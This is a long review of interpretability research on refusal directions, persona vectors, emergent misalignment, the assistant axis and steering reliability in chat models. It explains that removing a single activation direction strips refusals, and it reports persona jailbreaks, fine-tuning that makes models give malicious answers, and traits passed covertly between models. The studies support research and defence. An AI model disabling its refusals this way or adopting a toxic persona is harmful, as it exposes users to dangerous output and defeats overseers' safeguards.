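Software wraps each request to a chat model in a template, whose tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer at every template token after the request. They rejected vectors that failed to induce refusal when added, and those whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only raise the score of a word like "I", which begins many refusals. They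 then chose the remaining vector whose removal reduced refusal the most.

Arditi and colleagues then added the chosen vector, at the layer it came from, while the models processed 100 harmless requests that they would normally answer. This made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.

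"Single" in this study means one direction per model, and the best token position and layer for finding it varied between models. The best position was the last template token in nine of the 13 models. The best layer was about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B but more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. With the direction's vector added, the average log-odds that a reply to a harmless validation request would begin like a refusal were 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which is near certainty, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which is about even.

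The post that previewed the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, gives a further argument. The first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless requests, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. The post calls this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but any two groups whose averages are far enough apart would produce the same result. If two equally large groups have averages a distance D apart, the gap adds D²/4 to the variance along the line connecting the averages. When D is large, that line becomes the first principal component. D is probably large here, because requests for help with crimes differ a great deal from requests to rewrite a sentence.

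Arditi and colleagues describe their paper more cautiously, as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to extract the direction.

The paper also leaves open what the direction represents, and its prompts could not have settled the question. Its validation and test sets included only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so harm and refusal always occurred together. In the yoga reply, the vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have forced a refusal for which the model then produced a reason.

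### Harmfulness and refusal

Outside such filtered sets, models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these cases to separate harmfulness from refusal in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They recorded activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template after it. At each position they computed one average for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. They then measured which average the mismatched requests were closer to:

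s = cos(x, refused harmful average) − cos(x, answered harmless average)

At the end of the request, s depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were on average closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed and s depended mainly on whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 this appeared only in later layers.

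Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 the best refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

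Zhao and colleagues tested whether the directions do different things by adding a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. A vector that makes a request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly", while one that only pushes the model towards refusing words should produce "No".

For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", but this is weak evidence because a vector with no effect would have done the same. Subtracting the refusal direction is more informative because it tended to change the answer to "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made a harmless request seem even safer and kept the answer at "No". So the refusal direction seems to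 affect how the model replies more than how it assesses the request.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that models often represent a request's harmfulness correctly even when they respond wrongly. Their evidence is stronger for unnecessary refusals than for harmful requests that the models answered. They averaged s over all layers at the end of each request and used the sign of the average to classify the request.

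| Model | Refused harmless requests classified as harmless | Answered harmful requests classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

In two of the models, the score missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered. Many of these failures to refuse may therefore begin with a wrong assessment of harm.

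When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept such requests, but the harmfulness score hardly changed. They report similar results for the refusal representation. This is odd if the representation at the end of the template determines whether the model refuses, and it suggests that fine-tuning can also change how later layers use that representation.

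### Do all refusals use the same direction?

A model may refuse a request because it could cause harm, because the model can't do what the user asks, or because the request leaves out essential information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, divided refusals into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern the model's limits (including questions that treat it as a person), two concern unclear or unanswerable requests, and one covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

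In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions computed from repeated samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.95 or more, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences.

Cosines near 0.5 could arise even if the categories shared no refusal signal. Joad and colleagues took the harmless prompts for ten of the categories from the same pool. If the average activations for these harmless prompts and for two kinds of refusal are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the two refusal averages then meet at 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

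The steering results are better evidence that the directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues tested every direction on the same 200 prompts, 100 that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones. The unsteered model refused 50% of each group. The table shows five of the 11 directions. Each pair of percentages gives the refusal rate for prompts that the model should refuse, then for harmless ones. The last column comes from a separate test with 25 prompts per direction.

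| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | Gemma's most common reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% | Its own limits |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% | The request is unclear |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% | Its own limits |
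| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% | Safety or ethics |
| Unqualified professional advice | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% | Safety or ethics |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions have much the same effect on whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. This describes Gemma well. But in Llama and Qwen, steering with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds, so the style of refusal depended less on the direction. The direction for incomplete requests hardly changed Qwen's refusal rate.

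The table may also make the directions look more alike than they are, because differences disappear once a model refuses nearly everything. When Joad and colleagues steered more weakly, refusals of both kinds of prompt still rose together, though more gradually for some categories unrelated to safety.

Removing the directions had different effects. Removing a direction from one category usually stopped few refusals in a mixed set of prompts, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together stopped refusals broadly in all three models. The paper is not entirely consistent about the general safety direction. Its text reports that removing this direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but its results for the mixed set show only a small effect. That small effect is also hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' findings.

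Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions can have similar effects. For each category, they picked the ten directions from the autoencoder's dictionary that were most selectively active during correct refusals. A few of these appeared in most categories, and many others in only one or two. They interpret the common ones as a shared core of refusal and the rest as specific to a topic or style. Steering with the average of a category's ten directions also increased refusals, while random sets from the dictionary had much weaker effects.

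The shared core is still hard to interpret. The language model that labelled the dictionary directions described several shared ones as harmful content in one dataset and as missing abilities in another. Joad and colleagues also looked only at a token just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal matters more than harm. Categories that look similar there may differ more at the end of the request.

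### How an average can work for every category

A simple example reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose a model represents three kinds of refusal along perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and harmless requests are at (0, 0, 0). If the three kinds are equally common in the contrast set, the difference in means is

(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has length √(3 × 1/9) = 0.58. Scaled to length one, it becomes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so its cosine with each of the three directions is 0.58. It is fairly similar to all three, although no refusal in the data lies along it.

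The effect of an intervention depends on how later layers use the activation. Their output might depend on the total of the three numbers or on each number separately. The table compares a model that refuses when the total exceeds 0.5 with one that refuses when any single number exceeds 0.5.

| Request and intervention | Activation | Refuses if it uses the total? | Refuses if it checks each number? |
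|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, add the average direction | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | yes | yes |
| Harmless, add the second direction | (0, 1, 0) | yes | yes |
| First kind, no change | (1, 0, 0) | yes | yes |
| First kind, remove the second direction | (1, 0, 0) | yes | yes |
| First kind, remove the first direction | (0, 0, 0) | no | no |
| First kind, remove the average direction | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | no | yes |

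Adding any of these vectors causes refusal in both models, so we can't use steering to tell whether the kinds of refusal share a mechanism. The two models differ only when we remove the average direction. Joad and colleagues found that removing their pooled direction worked broadly, which favours a model whose later layers combine the different signals. Such a model also explains how directions from single categories can transfer well when added but poorly when removed.

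Real categories overlap more than those in the example, so an average is even more effective. If every pair among 11 directions has a cosine of 0.5, their average has a cosine of √((1 + 10 × 0.5)/11) = 0.74 with each direction.

### Cones of effective directions

A difference in means produces one vector per contrast set, so it can't show how many other directions would also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead. They started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it prevented refusals of harmful ones. The training also penalised changes to the model's replies to harmless requests.

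They then extended the search to whole regions of activation space. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ, a concept cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. A negative λ would work against refusal, so the cone is much smaller than the subspace that the vectors span. In five dimensions it contains 1/2⁵, or about 3%, of the subspace's directions.

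Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The least effective directions became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped beyond four dimensions.

A single mechanism can still produce a cone. In the example above, a model that uses the total chooses between refusing and answering based on that one quantity, yet adding any combination of the three directions with non-negative weights raises it. But if the total is spread evenly over five perpendicular directions, removing one of them takes away only a fifth. The fact that so many directions work when removed is therefore stronger evidence of complexity than the fact that they work when added.

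Removing one direction could still disable the others. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) and the next layer copies the first number into the second, which gives (1, 1). If we remove the first direction before that layer, both numbers end up at zero, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

Wollschläger and colleagues found effects of this kind in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that removing either direction made activations in later layers point less strongly along the other. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions u and w meet it if, at every layer, removing u doesn't change the cosine between the activation and w, and removing w doesn't change the cosine between the activation and u.

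Training with this criterion produced several refusal directions that hardly affected one another or the difference-in-means direction. Those found later were less effective, but all worked much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no improvement.

A threshold explains how these directions produce refusal better than independent backups, which can't be right. If each direction could sustain refusal alone, removing the difference in means would not stop the model refusing. Suppose instead that three directions contribute 1 each and the model refuses when the total exceeds 2.5. Removing any one of them leaves 2, which stops the refusal, and adding 3 along any one of them to a harmless request causes a refusal. Each direction would then seem both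 necessary and sufficient, although none is the only mechanism.

These results have two limitations. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same target replies, produced by steering with the difference in means, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Directions trained for their effects can also work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. To address this, the team showed that specially optimised text added to a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions. This shows that text can affect the direction, but not that ordinary requests make the model use it.

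### What "single" can still mean

The claim that a single direction can control refusal has held up well. In a wide range of open chat models, one vector computed from a few hundred prompts or fewer is enough to cause refusals or prevent most of them. The evidence doesn't support the claim that this vector is the only one that does so, or that it represents one concept. The assessment of harm has its own direction at an earlier token, and requests that a model refuses for different reasons produce different activations.

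I think the evidence best fits a claim between these two, that several signals (including harm, missing information and the model's own limits) feed into a common decision near the end of the template.

This account fits both the broad effect of the pooled direction and the dictionary directions shared between categories. If it is right, "single" describes the point where the signals converge, and a difference in means works because it overlaps with most of those signals. Confirming the account would require tracing the components that write and read these directions, including in newer models, because all four studies used open chat models released by 2024.

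## Can directions explain character traits and misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning?

Traits broader than refusal, such as sycophancy, malice or a habit of making things up, can affect almost any reply. Researchers have found directions for these traits but have not explained them with circuits. The main difficulty is measuring them, because no single token shows whether a reply is sycophantic. Most studies use a second language model, called a judge, to score the replies, so their conclusions can't be more reliable than its scores.

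### From a description to a vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for such directions. Their method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and has four steps:

1. Turn the description into instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite, and write questions that give the trait a chance to show.
2. Let the model answer the questions under both kinds of instruction.
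3. Have a judge score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail on either.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, and compute the difference in means between the two groups.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed this method with 20 questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and five phrasings of each instruction. The activations come from the model's own answers instead of the prompt, so the vector includes whatever else distinguishes those answers, such as their tone, and possibly the effect of being told to play a villain.

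Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the method to extract trait vectors from 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, taken during pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished chat model, and a second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results. The researchers conclude that chat training inherits these directions and mainly adjusts how strongly each trait shows.

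However, the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lay along the later one. If a vector that differs this much still raises the trait score, successful steering can't show which direction the model uses.

### From a higher score to a trait

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits, from empathy to hyperbole, in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added at most 10 points. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. They infer that these traits are part of how the models normally work, not separate directions that steering could activate. But a trait that starts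 at 95 can gain only 5 points on this scale, whatever its vector represents. Subtracting the vectors would have been a better test, but the study only added them.

The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so one of the two models graded its own replies. As a check, Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score a third model's replies for three traits. Their scores followed similar curves as steering increased. This supports using the judge for broad trends, but the check covered only three of the 53 traits and, by design, did not test how gpt-oss-20b scores its own replies.

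Traits also overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness have a correlation of 0.601. Steering with the nervousness vector alone also affected carelessness, though less than it affected nervousness. The paper calls this targeted steering, but someone who measured only carelessness could have mistaken the vector for one that represents carelessness.

When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at full strength to Qwen3-8B, both scores for some pairs of traits ended more than 20 points below what either vector had achieved alone. The traits may interfere with each other, but the length of the combined vector could also explain the drop. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one that is 1.41 times as long, and adding a longer vector does more damage to the text.

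Steering methods should be compared at equal text quality, so *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares them at the strength where each has a coherence score of 80. The difference in means reached average trait scores of 46 and 50 in two Llama models and 75 in Qwen2.5-7B. Another kind of fixed vector, fitted by training, reached 78 and 88 in the Llama models and 74 in Qwen. The difference in means isn't the best fixed vector for raising the score in the Llama models, which is another reason not to equate it with the trait.

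Even an accurate trait score can miss behaviour that matters. A less sycophantic adviser should object when there is good reason to. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), steering a chat model against its sycophancy vector raised warranted objections only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a direction built from replies with constructive objections raised them to 39%, while unwarranted objections rose from 1% to 5%. The sycophancy vector evidently has little control over the model's judgement of when to object. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures behaviour more directly by recording what the model does, such as how much money it shares, alongside the judge's rating.

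### Predicting and preventing changes in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to detect such changes and to filter training data, reasoning that examples further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own answers would probably make the model more sycophantic.

They also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A simple example shows why this might work. Suppose the model needs a projection of 5 onto the sycophancy vector to fit the training answers, and it starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection reaches 5. If researchers add 4 during fine-tuning, the model already fits the answers, so the weights don't need to change. When they remove the 4, the projection returns to 1.

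Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using the original method for building the vectors. Fine-tuning without steering raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning with the strongest steering. The last column shows how often the models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test, without steering and then with it.

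| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Preventative steering only partly suppressed the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. Scores on general-knowledge tests, which earlier evaluations had relied on, hardly changed, so those tests alone would not have revealed the effect on refusal. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. Training on hallucinated answers had also made the model refuse less, so the vector may contain a general willingness to answer anything, which would contribute to both hallucinating and failing to refuse. But the study didn't compare the vector with a random one, and each figure comes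 from a single run.

### A bad lesson that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. This is called emergent misalignment. When the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

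Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction behind the effect by computing the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones. Adding this vector to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it made several differently fine-tuned models more aligned. The transfer between models matters because a vector that captured only the subject or wording of one model's bad answers shouldn't make models trained on other data more aligned.

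Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million directions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had increased most. Finally, they steered with each of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

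The researchers chose these ten directions for their effect on misalignment, so it is unsurprising that the directions steer it. The texts that activate them are more informative. The strongest direction, which the paper calls "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Several others are active on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona direction's activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

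Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce the model's error by strengthening a character who would give such advice, which also strengthens that character's other habits. Their results also support the idea of predicting changes from training data. The toxic persona direction became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

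However, no single direction in the dictionary fully explains the misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire direction did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of misbehaviour as steering with any single direction produced. The researchers say that explaining how the directions interact may require studying circuits.

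Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning and whether fine-tuning needs it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as carefully cautious, so the answer's wording couldn't cause the difference in activations. Nadaf computed a four-dimensional subspace from such differences in each of four domains. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

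Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, but adding a random vector of equal length had no such effect. The removal result is limited evidence, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data and so had no narrow behaviour to generalise.

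Trait scores can also be coarse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values for alignment, so a rate based on a cutoff at 30 mostly reflected how often it gave one particular number. By this measure, Betley and colleagues' main control failed to replicate. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the educational version gave 4.5–8.0%.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity in how traits spread that a direction doesn't account for. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured how often the behaviour appeared in that subject and in others. They converted each rate to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and training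 settings then fell close to the same straight line. The fitted line lets researchers estimate how far a trait will spread without looking at activations. However, predictions for a model left out of the fit were much better for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) than for unsafe advice (0.67).

For unsafe advice, the slope of the line from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Qwen2.5-14B was then steered at one layer at a time, using vectors built by Soligo and colleagues' method. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and the slope didn't fall with depth as it had in fine-tuning. The vector can produce unsafe advice, but it doesn't explain why training early layers makes the behaviour spread further.

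### The assistant axis

If emergent misalignment is a change of character, we need to know how a model's usual character relates to the others it can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and generated 1,200 answers per role. After a judge removed out-of-character answers, they averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis to the averages.

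The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. It ordered the roles very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default character, the Assistant, lay almost at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. They recommend this difference in means over the principal component because another model's first component might represent something else.

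The Assistant's position at the end of the axis is a real finding, since its average wasn't among the vectors used to compute the component. But the axis is the main dimension only for this list of roles, which Lu and colleagues drew up with another language model. Characters in a list with many ghosts, hermits and bards will differ greatly in how much they resemble an assistant. A list of professions might have a different first component. The researchers did obtain a similar first component from 240 traits instead of roles, which partly answers this concern. The persona components accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

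They tested the axis on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, in this case by assigning it a harmful persona. Their method, activation capping, intervenes only when the projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

x' = x − min(v·x − τ, 0)·v

With τ = 5, a projection of 2 rises to 5, while a projection of 7 stays the same. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The harmfulness judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies, so this result was measured more reliably than most trait scores.

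But a persona can be far from the Assistant without being malicious. In Qwen, the projection onto the Assistant direction had a correlation of only 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues also think the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a linear direction is "likely flawed", because activations may encode some of its character non-linearly, and some may be stored in the weights without ever appearing in the activations.

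### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that these vectors influence the model's output. The main axes of variation among the vectors matched two dimensions from human psychology, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

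Two papers also found the correlation for valence in open models. Hollowell (2026) generated 205,200 new stories with Claude and computed the vectors in a Gemma 2 model without chat training. The correlation for valence was 0.72 (*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*). In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

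Results for arousal have been less reliable. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 but doesn't count it as a replication, because it appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories, but below 0.21 when Apertus wrote them. Part of a model's apparent map of emotions may therefore come from the texts researchers use to build the map.

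Labelling the vectors is also difficult. Hollowell found that at least 52% of them were most active on tokens that don't express a concept. Even when a text contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time.

Anthropic calls these representations "functional emotions" and doesn't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even the functional claim is only partly supported. In animals and people, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors adjust its output without doing so.

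### Traits passed from model to model

Some traits are simple enough to measure without a judge. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long a preference for owls survives when models learn from each other's output. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and measured the preference by counting replies that mentioned one. A human annotator checked 340 replies and agreed with the count on all of them. Each fine-tuned model wrote number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model was trained on these sequences and wrote new ones for the next copy, and the process continued for ten generations. Cloud and colleagues had already shown that a trait can pass through one such step, which they called subliminal learning.

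To find a direction for the trait, Vo and colleagues gave a teacher and the original model the same prompts and subtracted the original's average activation from the teacher's. They measured each lineage along the direction from the other two teachers, so that nothing specific to its own teacher could inflate the result. Owl mentions fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, but at layer 24 the tenth generation retained 57.5% of its teachers' shift along the direction.

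When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the text that normally precedes a conversation, the tenth generation mentioned no owls in 180 replies. Its activations were still shifted along the direction on every prompt, while a control lineage without the owl training showed essentially no shift. They then took the difference between the tenth-generation models and the original model and added it to the original. With this addition, the original mentioned owls in 18.9% of replies, again without the system prompt. The tenth-generation models evidently retained something that could produce the trait even when their own replies didn't show it.

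However, a positive projection didn't always indicate owls. Vo and colleagues made a decoy by subtracting one dolphin direction from another, and the tenth generation had shifted along it by a similar amount. Steering with the decoy produced almost no owls, which revealed an error that they would have missed from the projection alone.

Strong steering also distorted the owl count. With a direction built from prompts about owls, about two thirds of replies mentioned owls at medium strength, but 97% of those replies were classed as degraded in blind grading. At the highest strength, mentions fell to 14% because much of the text was too damaged to contain the word. The 18.9% result also required a vector 93% as long as a typical activation. Since the main direction came from teachers with a known preference, this method can confirm a suspected trait but can't discover an unknown one.

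## Do directions still work on new prompts and in long conversations?

If a direction explains a behaviour, it should work on prompts that weren't used to compute it. Most steering results are averages over many prompts, and an average can rise even when steering shifts the behaviour the wrong way on a large minority of them. Some researchers have therefore measured the effect on each prompt separately. Others have checked whether a direction still works with different wording, in a long conversation or after further training.

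### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, carried out the first systematic test. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. One of the two answers to each question matches the behaviour. To build a vector, they appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation at the answer token, and computed the difference in means. They then added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the vector at the last token of new questions, and fitted a straight line to

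logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

The slope of this line, called steerability, is positive if steering works. For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative, meaning that adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. In several datasets this happened for almost half the questions.

The answer format explains part of the variation. Suppose adding the vector raises the matching answer's advantage by b, but also raises the advantage of A over B by t, whatever A stands for. The total change is b + t when A is the matching answer and b − t when B is. With b = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the changes are 1.3 and −0.3. If A and B are the matching answer equally often, the average change is 0.5, which looks like a success even though the vector shifted half the answers in the wrong direction.

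Tan and colleagues randomised which letter went with the behaviour, so a simple preference for one letter should have cancelled out of the vector. The bias appeared anyway, and the letter it favoured depended on the dataset. A dataset about accepting correction was easier to steer when the matching answer was B, while one about self-awareness was easier to steer when it was A. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". The answer format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

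A behaviour can have a direction even if steering along it has uneven effects. If the later layers were linear, adding a vector would change the logit of A minus the logit of B by the same amount for every question, so it would promote the behaviour when A matches it and suppress it equally when B does. Steering can therefore work here only if later layers combine the vector with information about what the letters stand for, and they may do this better for some questions than for others.

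Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding text that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average after the change. These correlations compare whole datasets, so we can't use them to determine whether steering shifted the answers to the same questions in the intended direction both times. The vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

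Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.769. Successful steering therefore depends more on the behaviour, or on the questions that represent it, than on the model.

These tests help evaluate the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts a direction that works throughout activation space. A vector that works on prompts like those used to compute it may only be a good local approximation, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Tan and colleagues point out that only tests on different prompts can distinguish these possibilities. Their own changes were fairly mild, since they only added an instruction to the same kind of multiple-choice question.

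### Signs that a vector will be reliable

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict whether steering will work. He used 36 datasets from the same collection and only the Llama model. He computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

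The first predictor is agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. Suppose one dataset has two pairs with differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another has two pairs with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both datasets give the vector (1, 0), but agreement is 0.71 in the first and 0.32 in the second.

The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes. Braun projected the activations onto it and calculated

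d' = distance between the class averages / √(average of the two variances)

If the class averages are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4. If the standard deviation is 2, d' is 1. For normally distributed classes, a cutoff halfway between the averages classifies 98% of activations correctly when d' is 4 and 69% when it is 1.

Both measures correlated significantly with larger steering effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, the logit difference rose by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

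Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. This is a reasonable reading of the correlations, but low agreement may have a simpler cause. Each pair's difference also includes features specific to its question, and a lot of this noise would lower the cosines even if the behaviour had a good direction. Braun also found that linear discriminant analysis could fully separate the classes in a dataset where steering worked poorly, but this is weak evidence with 1,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions.

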